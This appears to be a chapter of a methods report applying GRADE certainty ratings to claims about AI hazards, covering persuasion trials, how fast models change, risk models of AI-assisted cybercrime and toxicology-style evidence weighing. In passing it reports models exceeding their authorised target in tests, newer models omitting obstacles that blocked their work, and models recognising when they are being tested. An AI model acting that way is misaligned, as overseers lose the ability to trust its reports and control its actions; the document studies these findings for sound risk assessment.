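A panel deciding whether to restrict political chatbots would probably also treat lasting change as critical. Five to ten months later, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the 4,055 people again. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its lead over human persuaders to 1.5 (0.5 to 2.4). About a third of the original participants are missing, and the researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, but people returned at similar rates whether they had talked to an AI or a human. A lenient assessor would leave this outcome at moderate, while a strict one would take off another level for risk of bias. The strict assessment would make the overall rating for the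 panel's decision low, regardless of how good the evidence is about the first 15 minutes.

### The objection to the starting levels

The persuasion claim rates well because researchers could run trials. Many questions about AI don't allow that, and if all other evidence starts at low certainty, a poor rating may seem settled before anyone has read the studies.

A review of machine-learning research seems to support this. In *Not Every Input Needs Everything*, Mai, Tran Quy and colleagues (2026) examined 2,289 studies of routing, which covers methods for choosing which part of a model, which model or which AI agent should handle a request. They adapted GRADE's five domains to rate their main findings. Every claim that one approach did better than another was rated low or very low certainty, including one based on 1,163 studies.

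The starting level is probably not why the claim with 1,163 studies was rated low. In their methods section, Mai and colleagues start comparative claims at low, but in the note on their table of ratings, every claim starts at high and loses a level for each serious concern. This claim had two serious concerns, risk of bias and indirectness, which would bring it down to low even from a start at high. Across the whole review, 38% of the comparisons were at high risk of bias, and only a quarter of the studies reported repeated runs or any other measure of random variation. Among studies built on pretrained language models, 95% did not address whether the test questions had leaked into the training data.

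Machine-learning researchers can also avoid confounding more easily than doctors can. They can give two systems the same test questions, so that the questions cannot explain a difference in the scores. An adaptation of GRADE for AI could reasonably start evidence from such experiments at high certainty. Mai and colleagues, however, compared results from separate papers that had each chosen their own baseline, so it is fair to start that evidence at low certainty.

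The objection is much older in epidemiology and public health, and has more force there. Nobody can randomly assign people to decades of polluted air, so even the best feasible study starts two levels below a randomized trial. Critics in these fields also complain that a careful study starts at the same level as a careless one, and that officials and companies read "low certainty" as "probably untrue".

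GRADE's defenders can reply that the rating measures how much doubt remains, and even the best possible study may leave a lot. They can add that a low starting rating can be raised. Smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by far more than five, so the evidence from non-randomised studies of it can be raised to high. Guyatt and colleagues also mention treatments, such as resuscitation after the heart stops, whose effects are so obvious that nobody has thought a formal study worthwhile. They describe ROBINS-I, a checklist that replaces the automatic low start with an assessment of confounding in each study. In principle both approaches should lead to the same final rating, although review teams find the checklist difficult and often misuse it.

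These replies work for large effects, but many pollutants come nowhere near doubling a person's risk. A small effect can still kill many people if everyone breathes the same air, yet the rule for large effects will never raise the rating of the evidence for it. Some researchers have therefore changed the starting level. The Navigation Guide review of PFOA, for example, started its human studies at moderate.

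Like air pollution, chatbots may have a small effect on each of a very large number of people. For long-term harms of this kind, where a trial is impractical, it is defensible to start the certainty rating at moderate. But reviewers should choose that starting point before they see the results, and should also report the rating that the usual starting point would have given. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether "moderate" reflects better evidence or a more lenient rule.

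## Judging how far evidence from current AI models carries over to later ones

Most published tests of AI concern a model that its developer has since replaced. In GRADE, this mismatch between the model tested and the models in use counts as indirectness, which can lower a claim's rating even if its starting level was fair. The persuasion claim has already lost a level for indirectness, mainly because people typed to each other instead of talking. Indirectness is a bigger problem for the agent-failure claim, because nearly all the evidence for it comes from older models doing simulated work.

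A mismatch alone is not a reason to rate down certainty. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt and colleagues tell assessors to judge, for each PICO element, how likely the mismatch is to change the size of the effect substantially. If a drug works equally well in men and women, a trial in men is good evidence about women.

### What medicine does with mismatched studies

Whether to rate a study down for differences from the case in question depends largely on how the assessor found it. A search for trials of a heart drug will turn up some whose patients are a little older than the patients in question or have more additional illnesses. Guyatt and colleagues see little reason to rate down for these differences, because they seldom change the relative effect of a treatment. A drug that cuts deaths by a fifth in one group usually cuts them by about a fifth in another, even if one group was much sicker at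 the start. They make exceptions for trials in which many patients didn't take the treatment, trials that compare it with a poor alternative, and trials that measure only a surrogate outcome.

When direct evidence is missing or weak, the assessor may deliberately look elsewhere, for instance at trials in adults to answer a question about children. Rating down is usually right in this case, because the assessor chose those studies knowing that they differ in some important way. Indirect evidence is still worth looking for. Guideline panels sometimes report "no evidence" when they mean no direct evidence, but Guyatt and colleagues prefer even very low certainty evidence to a decision based on none.

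A review of heart valve replacement in dialysis patients shows that indirect evidence can sometimes give more certainty than direct evidence. Unlike valves made from biological tissue, mechanical valves require long-term anticoagulants, which are drugs that prevent clotting. Observational studies comparing the two valves gave only very low certainty about bleeding, so the reviewers looked for trials of warfarin, a common anticoagulant, in other kinds of patients. In the five trials they found that compared warfarin with a placebo, patients on warfarin bled about three times as often (rate ratio 2.99, 95% interval 1.46 to 6.13). After rating down for the difference in patients, the reviewers had moderate certainty that mechanical valves lead to more bleeding. The trial results presumably carried over because warfarin acts on clotting in much the same way whoever takes it.

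Evidence about a drug's harms often carries over from one group of patients to another when evidence about its benefits does not. Trials in a rare disease may be so small that the interval around a side effect is very wide, and assessors would then rate certainty down two levels for imprecision. If many people with more common illnesses have already taken the drug in trials, assessors can use the evidence on harms from those trials and rate down one level or not at all. Reviewers have done this for steroids in chronic urticaria (persistent hives), using trials in other inflammatory conditions. Guyatt and colleagues think it unwise to do the same for benefits, and cite the misguided enthusiasm for hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin at the start of the covid-19 pandemic.

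Good evidence can become outdated, as it did for two antibody treatments for covid-19. In 2020 and 2021, randomised trials found that casirivimab combined with imdevimab reduced deaths, and so did sotrovimab alone. The World Health Organization recommended both treatments, which neutralise the virus by binding to its spike protein. Then the omicron variant, with an altered spike protein, became dominant. Nobody had run a trial in patients with omicron, but in laboratory tests the antibodies neutralised it much less well. The guideline panel concluded that the original trials were now only "very indirect" evidence and that the drugs were very unlikely to work, and it made strong recommendations against them.

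The trials had been sound, but the virus had changed in the place where the drugs act. AI models are more like the virus than like the dialysis patients, because developers alter them every few months.

### How fast the models change

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this. It gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and grades each task by how long it took people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow about tenfold in a year, so a year-old test concerned models with roughly a tenth of the present time horizon. The same will be true of a test from November 2026 by the end of 2027, when the agent-failure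 claim runs out.

Evidence used to age more slowly. Bengio and colleagues reported an average doubling time of seven months. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The newest figure works out to about 110 days. An assessor therefore can't keep assuming that AI evidence stays relevant for the same length of time.

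The gain in ability represented by a tenfold increase in an AI model's time horizon depends on the starting point, and such an increase does not mean ten times the danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly any harder for AI. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than making the next tenfold increase, from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

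Progress also varies with the kind of task. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up on several measures of AI ability, but cautions that this may not be true of tasks whose answers are hard to verify. METR's update included some tasks of this kind. Its staff asked models to design new AI evaluations and judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A year-old finding about programming is probably badly out of date, but one about research judgement may be less so.

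### The four PICO elements in tests of AI

In a persuasion trial, people are the population and the model is part of the intervention. Many safety tests have no human participants. In those tests, the models are the population, as patients are in medicine, and the intervention is the setting in which testers run them. The table compares the likelihoods that Guyatt and colleagues give for medicine with a judgement for AI.

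| PICO element | Usual mismatch in AI evidence | Likelihood of rating down in medicine | Likelihood of rating down for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | An older model | Low | High, unless the direction of change is clear |
| Intervention | A different scaffold or deployment | Intermediate | High |
| Comparison | A weak human baseline | Substantial, if a good treatment already exists | Substantial |
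| Outcome | A benchmark or simulated task | High | High |

The largest difference from medicine is in the population, because few patient characteristics eliminate a drug's effect, while a behaviour that is common in one AI model can be absent from tests of a newer one. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards that OpenAI adds to its products, did so 48% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The tested behaviour is very close to the one in the agent-failure claim, and a prediction of the newer model's score based on the older one's would have been badly wrong.

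The intervention includes the scaffold, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and standing instructions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that, in two tests, these November 2026 models failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. The same model can therefore give different results under different scaffolds, so a study that doesn't describe its scaffold is hard to apply elsewhere. Guyatt and colleagues rate down medical evidence for the same fault. Reports of cardiac rehabilitation trials described the programmes so poorly that hospitals offered something substantially different from what had worked.

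Whether a test counts as direct also depends on who is asking. Guyatt and colleagues discuss a trial that invited people in three countries to have a colonoscopy. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, though many people never attended. Among Norwegians, the researchers estimated a 45% reduction for those who did attend. The 18% figure is more useful to a minister planning a screening programme, and the 45% figure is more useful to a person deciding whether to go. Similarly, testing a model without safeguards gives fairly direct evidence of what it tends to do by itself, but less direct evidence of what customers will encounter, which is the subject of the agent-failure claim.

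Medicine has an established way to handle devices that change quickly. Continuous glucose monitors, for example, have gone from sensors that lasted a few days to systems that last for weeks and can control an insulin pump. Guideline writers have either excluded studies of obsolete monitors or kept them and lowered the certainty rating. Assessors of AI hazards have the same options, but excluding studies of every superseded model would often leave them with no evidence.

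A new product can look better than it is when it is compared with a weak alternative. Eight trials of newer antipsychotic drugs gave the control group 20 mg of haloperidol a day, well above the recommended dose, which made the new drugs' side effects look milder by comparison. Of 49 myeloma trials, seven began enrolling patients into a control treatment after another trial had shown a better one, and drug companies were the main funders of all seven. AI studies have the same problem when they compare a model with people who have no particular skill, as several of the persuasion studies did.

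Trials of AI assistance also need a comparison that fits the question. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned people to work with one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. If the control group had worked without AI, the trial would have measured the total effect of AI assistance rather than the newer model's advantage over the older one.

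This distinction matters for trials of AI help with dangerous tasks. A regulator deciding whether to allow a new model's release needs to know what it adds to the models people can already use, and comparing it with a control group that has no AI would exaggerate that. METR's task was harmless, so its result is only indirect evidence about dangerous tasks. But it shows that replacing a model with its successor can change the size of the effect considerably.

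### Surrogate outcomes and models that recognise a test

The biggest problem in both fields is that studies measure outcomes other than the ones that matter. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review that compared surgery with a procedure done through the skin for a narrowed heart valve. Patients care about whether symptoms of heart failure return over the years, but the six trials, with 458 patients, measured valve area at 30 months. The reviewers inferred symptoms from valve area and rated the certainty of the evidence very low because of indirectness, imprecision and inconsistency.

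The number of levels to deduct for indirectness depends on how closely the surrogate follows the real outcome. In severe kidney disease, disturbances of calcium and phosphate can lead to fractures. A trial that measures only calcium and phosphate might lose two levels, while one that measures bone density might lose one, because bone density may predict fractures better. For the agent-failure claim, a score on a programming benchmark is like the calcium measurement, because it is only distantly related to a $100 million loss. A count of how often agents exceed their authority in a realistic copy of a company's systems is more like the bone density measurement.

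Good scores on AI benchmarks often fail to carry over to ordinary work. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed a widely used coding benchmark, because the code was poor or broke a project's conventions. The length of task a model can complete also depends on the success rate required. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%.

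Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the real-work figure for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted a general index of benchmark scores into time horizons, and real work may include tasks that nobody could complete as set. Even if the true ratio were only 5, METR's time horizons would be a poor direct measure of what an agent can do in a business, though they are more useful for showing how quickly models change.

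A test becomes still less direct if the model recognises it as a test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports alignment tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which check whether the model behaves as its developer intends. The model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most of them, apart from the omitted obstacles, but it showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores are therefore bad news, because tests are likely to become more misleading while the challenges grow harder.

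Trials of very demanding treatments, such as strict diets, offer a partial parallel from medicine. They may attract unusually committed patients, whose results are a poor guide to what ordinary patients will achieve. A model that behaves well because it detects that it is being tested is harder to assess. An assessor can measure how many patients kept to a diet, but can't easily measure how much a model's behaviour depended on detecting the test. Mowshowitz may be too pessimistic about what the scores mean, but a good score from such a model should still be rated down as evidence of how it behaves in use.

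### How much stability an assessor can assume

The medical rules rest on a regularity that doctors have checked many times: relative effects seldom differ much between groups of patients, as one would expect given that people share most of their biology. AI has no equivalent regularity. A developer can change a model's behaviour deliberately, as OpenAI apparently did between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, or by accident. Performance is uneven even within a single generation of agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved inference (running a trained model). The antibody panel also knew where the drugs attached to the virus, so a laboratory test of that attachment was informative, whereas nobody understands the mechanism behind most AI behaviour well enough to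 identify the one test that matters.

GRADE's default for patients is therefore wrong for AI models. An assessor with a study of last year's model should assume that its differences from later models matter unless there is a reason to think otherwise.

There is sometimes reason to expect evidence from current AI models to carry over to later ones. For example, the trend in time horizons is fairly stable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The time horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks, which might change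 the doubling time as well.

Agents' results on real work have improved along with their benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked tasks that the company's researchers delegated to agents. Between March and October, the share that agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate, though it is unlikely that agents became less capable.

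Knowing the direction of a change can be enough to decide whether to rate evidence down. Guyatt and colleagues cite trials comparing the kidney cancer drugs sunitinib and interferon-alfa. Patients who got worse on interferon-alfa could switch to sunitinib, which should have narrowed the gap between the groups. Sunitinib still did better, so its real advantage could only have been larger, and there was no need to rate the evidence down.

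The same reasoning applies to the persuasion claim. If newer models are at least as persuasive as the ones in the trials, the age of those models doesn't weaken the conclusion that AI is more persuasive than skilled humans. The claim then loses a level of certainty only because of the other mismatches, such as the lack of spoken conversation. The reasoning would fail if developers trained their models to be less persuasive.

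For the same reason, old evidence that a model had a dangerous ability stays informative longer than old evidence that it lacked one. If last year's agent could find its way into a company's payment system, this year's probably can too, but after a tenfold rise in time horizons, last year's failure is only weak evidence that this year's agent would fail. The agent-failure claim depends on tendencies as well as abilities, and tendencies are harder to extrapolate because a more capable agent may be more or less inclined to exceed its instructions.

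Researchers could reduce this guesswork by including an old and a new model in the same trial, as METR did. An assessor could then test whether the effect differs between generations, so the question becomes one of inconsistency rather than indirectness. In *Core GRADE 3*, Guyatt and colleagues treat such a difference as more credible if it appears within a trial and if chance is an unlikely explanation. Two generations can't establish what a third will do, but a difference that stayed small over several releases would be a good reason not to rate down certainty for the next one.

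No such trial is possible for the catastrophe claim. Every relevant study concerns weaker models and smaller harms, often in simulated settings, so the certainty rating would be very low even if each study were excellent. An assessor should still search for these studies and rate them. If the assessor reported "no evidence", the decision-maker would not learn that laboratory results exist or whether they support the claim.

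## Rating the outputs of simulations and decision models

When researchers cannot run the trial a question needs, they often build a model, a calculation that combines several pieces of evidence to estimate something nobody has measured. A model can be a single multiplication. If 10% of a group would have a stroke without treatment and a drug prevents a fifth of strokes, researchers can estimate that the drug would prevent two strokes per hundred people, even if no trial enrolled that group. A model of an epidemic may contain dozens of equations.

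At a workshop in Hamilton, Ontario, in 2017, Brozek and colleagues agreed on how GRADE users should rate the outputs of simulations and decision models. Researchers begin by describing an ideal target model, the one that would best represent the problem. Like a PICO question, it specifies the population, the exposures or interventions, and the outcomes, but it also specifies the relationships between them. Without this step, people tend to build whatever model the available data allow. An ideal model of AI-assisted cybercrime, for example, would include how defenders respond to new attacks, so readers could see when a real model left the defenders out.

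Researchers then have three options. Building a new model is nearly always best in principle, but it takes skill, money, time, and enough knowledge to tell whether the new model improves on the old ones. Adapting an existing model takes fewer resources, but its owner may keep it private or describe it too poorly for anyone to change it. Using the results of several models makes sense when nobody understands the subject well enough to pick the best one, which will often be the case with AI.

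### The weakest-input rule

A model can be wrong because its equations misrepresent the world or because its inputs are wrong. Brozek and colleagues therefore ask assessors to judge the credibility of the model separately from the certainty of its inputs. Assessors judge credibility by factors such as the model's structure and how well its builders tested it, and they rate the inputs using the ordinary GRADE ratings.

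They also separate two kinds of indirectness. The inputs may come from the wrong people or circumstances, or the output may estimate something other than what the decision-maker asked about. A model of birth defects after brief exposure to a chemical could have excellent inputs and still be a poor guide to the risk when mothers are exposed for years.

An output can be no more certain than the least certain input to which it is sensitive. Assessors vary the inputs to see which ones change the result. A poorly measured input doesn't lower the output's certainty if the result stays the same whatever value that input takes.

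An illustrative model of AI-assisted fraud in one country shows how the rule works. The model multiplies the number of attempts by the success rate and the damage per success. Suppose trials of fraudulent messages give moderate certainty about the success rate, incomplete police records give low certainty about the number of attempts, and loss figures disclosed by a handful of victims give very low certainty about the damage.

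| Input | Without AI | With AI | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 800,000 | 1,000,000 | Low |
| Success rate | 0.5% | 1% | Moderate |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | Very low |
| Expected annual loss | $200 million | $500 million | Depends on the claim |

The highest rating the output can receive depends on what the assessor claims.

| Claim | Inputs that matter | Highest possible rating |
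|---|---|---|
| With AI, losses exceed $300 million a year | All three | Very low |
| AI raises losses by more than half | Attempts and success rate | Low |
| AI raises losses by more than half if the number of attempts stays the same | Success rate | Moderate |

If the average damage could be as little as $10,000, losses with AI could be only $100 million, so the claim about $300 million depends on the weakest input. Average damage doesn't affect the other two claims because it is the same with and without AI. The number of attempts still affects the second claim, because criminals might use AI to send fewer but better-aimed messages. If attempts fell by 30% while the success rate doubled, losses would rise by only 40%. The last claim holds attempts fixed, so it avoids this problem. But if AI also helps criminals find richer victims, damage affects the comparison again, and the certainty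 ratings for all three claims fall to very low.

A weakness of the rule is that its sensitivity test depends on the range someone chooses for each input. Suppose the modeller assumes that damage lies between $40,000 and $60,000. Losses with AI then stay between $400 million and $600 million as damage varies, so the $300 million claim no longer seems sensitive to damage. The highest possible rating rises to "low", although nobody has learned anything about damage. Brozek and colleagues leave open how to decide whether a result is sensitive to an input. An assessor should at least give the worst-supported inputs wide ranges, whatever the modeller chose.

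Even a perfect version of this model would be only indirect evidence for the agent-failure claim. An expected loss of $500 million could consist of 10,000 losses averaging $50,000, with none near $100 million. The model also concerns criminals who use AI, while the claim concerns agents that exceed their instructions.

### What happened when reviewers rated models

The World Health Organization (WHO) used models in its guidelines long before it had a way to rate them. *Developing WHO guidelines* (Egger, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) found that 42 of 185 guidelines approved between 2007 and 2015 referred to modelling studies, but the guideline writers had rarely assessed those studies formally. Egger and colleagues proposed that modelling studies start at low certainty and move up or down from there. They also wanted guideline writers to present modelled outcomes separately from observed ones,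 and to include people other than modellers when judging a model's credibility.

Starting every model output at low certainty is simple, but it underrates a calculation that only multiplies two well-measured numbers. The weakest-input rule would let such a calculation keep a high rating. Low seems a reasonable starting point for a model with dozens of untested assumptions. Egger and colleagues would not base recommendations on some models at all, such as those whose predictions vary widely when the inputs change within plausible limits.

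Canelo-Aybar, Posso and colleagues (2021) applied the weakest-input approach in a European review, *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*. They found one randomised trial, 13 observational studies and 11 modelling studies. They started the certainty rating for the modelling studies at low because the main inputs had low or very low certainty. For example, the figures for how well mammograms detect cancer came from American registries that covered a wider range of ages and followed women for only a year.

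The reviewers then found further problems, including poor descriptions of how the models were built and heavy use of American data for a European question. They rated the certainty of every modelled comparison very low, including the estimate that annual screening of women aged 50–69 would prevent 165 to 205 more deaths per 100,000 than screening every two years, although models for Canada, Japan and Spain all supported it. Under a strict reading of the rule, the rating would have started at very low if any of the very low inputs affected the results. Some of the studies reported too little sensitivity analysis to show whether they did, but the final rating would have been the same either way.

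Brozek and colleagues promised more detailed guidance on how to judge credibility and combine it with the input ratings. Some reviewers have worked out the details for themselves. For a WHO-commissioned review, *Economic evaluation of physical activity mass media campaigns across the globe*, Pinheiro, Howard and colleagues (2022) devised a scale with five domains: reporting, inputs, credibility, outputs and directness. They used it on five models of whether advertising exercise is worth the money. In two models, campaigns saved money, while in another, each extra year of healthy life cost $130,740. The reviewers rated three models low and two very low.

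Whether a rating should include the quality of reporting is debatable, because Brozek and colleagues treat it as separate from the quality of the model. A good model may get a lower rating because its write-up is poor, but a reviewer can hardly give credit for tests that the paper doesn't describe.

None of the 16 modelling studies in these two reviews received a final certainty rating above low. They covered breast cancer and exercise, which scientists have researched for decades, so models of AI hazards are unlikely to be rated higher.

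### Quantitative models of AI risk

The most detailed attempt so far is SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), which has six steps. Researchers choose scenarios, break each one into measurable parts, and estimate the risk without AI. They then pick indicators of what an AI system can do, such as benchmark scores, estimate how each level of ability would change the parts, and combine the parts into an overall risk.

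*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step in the attack, such as getting into a network and then running malicious code. The figures for a world without AI came mainly from crime statistics, case studies and security companies.

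To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers asked experts how each number would change if criminals had an AI system that could solve a given benchmark task but nothing harder. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached took part. They judged one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the parts of five experts. These simulated experts also judged the ransomware scenario, for which the human experts expected a much larger rise in losses, sometimes more than ten times as large.

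In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems available in October 2025 raised the expected loss. The largest rise was for phishing, in which criminals trick people with fake messages. Neither of the two benchmarks tests that skill, since one consists of 40 hacking puzzles and the other of 40 real software flaws. The largest estimated effect is therefore based on some of the most indirect inputs.

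In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms, AI appeared to reduce losses. Murray and colleagues think this happened partly because the simulated experts gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline figures, which excluded some of the very large losses and lowered the average. A reader who saw only the final numbers might have attributed the whole reduction to AI.

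Under GRADE, the estimates of total loss would probably get a very low rating. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data link a benchmark score to a change in any of the four factors. They also found that all four contributed about equally to the uncertainty in the total, so an assessor can't dismiss the weakest input as unimportant. The output is also indirect, because the nine scenarios don't add up to the total risk from cybercrime, which a minister would want to know, and the model leaves out how defenders might respond to AI.

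The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The model is still useful because it gives a number for every step, so a critic can point to the one that seems wrong. It can also help researchers decide which missing fact to look for next.

Nuclear engineers and space agencies have long used a related method, probabilistic risk assessment. Engineers list the parts of a reactor, find out how often each fails, and calculate how often a combination of failures would damage the core. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer directly to AI. Nobody can divide a modern AI system into parts with known failure rates, and the system may fail in ways its designers never listed.

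Their version traces pathways from what an AI system can do to harm in society. Assessors place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, which may span a factor of ten. The likelihood is the product of three probabilities: that the capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows if they do. Broad bands avoid the false precision of a figure such as 3.7%, but they don't show what evidence supports them. Laboratory tests may give fairly good evidence that a capability exists, but the product still gets a very low certainty rating if there is almost no evidence about whether mass deaths would follow from its misuse.

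### Checking a model of something that has never happened

Forecasters can check a weather model every day. A ransomware model is harder to check, because AI systems and criminals' habits change at the same time, but people at least record losses each year. Nobody can check a model of the catastrophe claim against regular records like these. If one model gives the catastrophe a 1% probability and another gives it 10%, a decade without a catastrophe would be unsurprising under either, so it would barely help anyone choose between them.

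Researchers can still check parts of a model. Murray and colleagues secretly replaced three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, with false ones, then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve. The expert objected to all three false ones. This is good evidence that the expert read carefully and could spot errors of that size, but it doesn't establish that the other nine were right. The researchers also hope to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers. This would be a better test because the trials could prove the predictions wrong.

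A failed check on one important part can be enough to reject a model. Passing the checks is weaker evidence in its favour, because small errors compound when a model multiplies the probabilities of many steps. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with a true success rate of 80%, and experts put each at 90%. Each estimate is only 10 percentage points too high, but the experts' overall probability is 35%, when the true one is 11%.

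The parts may also affect one another. More criminals will probably attempt an attack if it becomes more likely to succeed, but the SaferAI model doesn't include this link. Checking a model's parts also can't reveal a route to disaster that the modellers left out. Such models can include an extra term for unlisted causes, which Murray and colleagues set to zero for simplicity. Omitting these causes is tolerable for ransomware, where most attacks resemble earlier ones, but it could remove a large part of the risk for the catastrophe claim.

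Agreement between models can provide some reassurance when nobody can observe the outcome. Egger and colleagues describe a comparison of models of HIV treatment. All of them suggested that treating many more people could substantially reduce new infections, although they disagreed more about the long term. Their agreement is somewhat reassuring because different groups had built the models with very different structures and assumptions.

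Several papers can also use the same model, and Brozek and colleagues warn against counting it more than once. In the breast-screening review, one American model, Model W, contributed to five of the 11 modelling studies. The five simulated cybersecurity experts raise the same problem, since all five were Claude Sonnet 4.5 with different instructions. They disagreed with one another less than the human experts did, perhaps only because they were the same system. An assessor who finds ten published estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe should therefore check how many separate models produced them. If several came from one model, the assessor should keep only the version whose inputs best fit the question.

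## Weighing animal, laboratory and human evidence together

To decide whether a chemical harms people, toxicologists often have to combine evidence such as a study of rats, an experiment on human cells in a dish and a survey of factory workers. They have no equations for doing this, as they would for combining the inputs to a model. Rating each group of studies separately doesn't settle how much weight the rat study should get relative to the survey of workers.

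EFSA calls this task weight-of-evidence assessment. *Guidance on the use of the weight of evidence approach* (Hardy, Benford and colleagues, 2017) defines it as integrating evidence to determine the relative support for possible answers to a question. The guidance divides the work into assembling, weighing and integrating the evidence.

### EFSA's three steps

Assessors begin by grouping studies into lines of evidence. They can put all human studies in one line or split them by type, whichever is more useful, but how the lines relate to one another matters more. Assessors may be able to answer whether a chemical damages the liver from either a rat study or a survey of workers, so these are standalone lines. Data on how toxic a chemical is and data on how much of it people eat are complementary, because assessors need both to estimate the risk. Assessors also record the evidence they left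 out, so that they can later consider whether it would have mattered.

Assessors then weigh each line of evidence for reliability and relevance. Reliability is how closely the information matches the thing it describes. Relevance is how much the evidence would contribute if it were perfectly reliable, which GRADE largely covers under indirectness. A flawless experiment on rats is reliable, but it may have little relevance if rats process the chemical differently. A survey of exposed workers is relevant, but it is unreliable if they misremember their exposure. Hardy and colleagues prefer statistical methods where these are practical, but point out that the usual ways of pooling studies capture only part of what matters. Pooling ten rat studies, for example, reduces random error but does not make the results more relevant to people.

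When assessors integrate lines of evidence, they also consider consistency, the extent to which the lines are compatible. A well-defined question has only one correct answer, so lines that conflict must differ in reliability or relevance. Hardy and colleagues warn against simply declaring the line that disagrees with the others unreliable. If the conflict remains after assessors have allowed for every known fault, there may be a fault that nobody has found, or the question may combine two different questions. Assessors must also allow for dependence, since two lines that share data or assumptions should not count as two separate confirmations. They can then leave out each line in turn to see whether the conclusion changes.

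The conclusion is a range of possible answers, with how well the evidence supports each. If assessors can't quantify that support at all, the probability of each answer could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and they should ask whether the evidence supports any conclusion.

### Two schemes with fixed rules

EFSA lets its assessors choose their method, while other bodies have written rules for which conclusion follows from a given pattern of evidence. Hardy and colleagues mention two methods that do this with a table and without formal probabilities. One is the method of the US National Toxicology Program's Office of Health Assessment and Translation (OHAT), and the other is the cancer classification of the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC).

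In OHAT's adaptation of GRADE, reviewers rate confidence in the human studies and in the animal studies separately, from high to very low. The starting level depends on design features, such as whether researchers controlled the exposure and had a comparison group, so a good animal experiment starts at high. Reviewers lower the ratings for GRADE's five weaknesses and can raise them if results agree across species. They then look up the two ratings in a grid, which gives a verdict such as "known", "presumed" or "suspected" hazard to humans. Finally, they consider mechanistic evidence (evidence about how the chemical acts in the body) and may move the verdict up or down if that evidence is strong.

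IARC gives mechanistic evidence a more definite role. Convincing evidence of cancer in animals alone puts a substance in Group 2B, "possibly carcinogenic". Adding strong mechanistic evidence from human cells raises the substance to Group 2A, "probably carcinogenic". If the strong mechanistic evidence comes from people who were exposed to the substance, IARC puts the substance in Group 1, "carcinogenic", even if nobody has done a good study of cancer rates in people.

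| Findings | OHAT | IARC |
|---|---|---|
| Strong human evidence | Known hazard | Group 1 |
| Moderate human evidence and strong animal evidence | Presumed hazard | Group 2A |
| The same, plus strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people | May rise to known hazard | Group 1 |
| Strong animal evidence, little human evidence, and strong evidence that the animal mechanism doesn't operate in people | Lower than the animal studies alone would give | Group 3, not classifiable |

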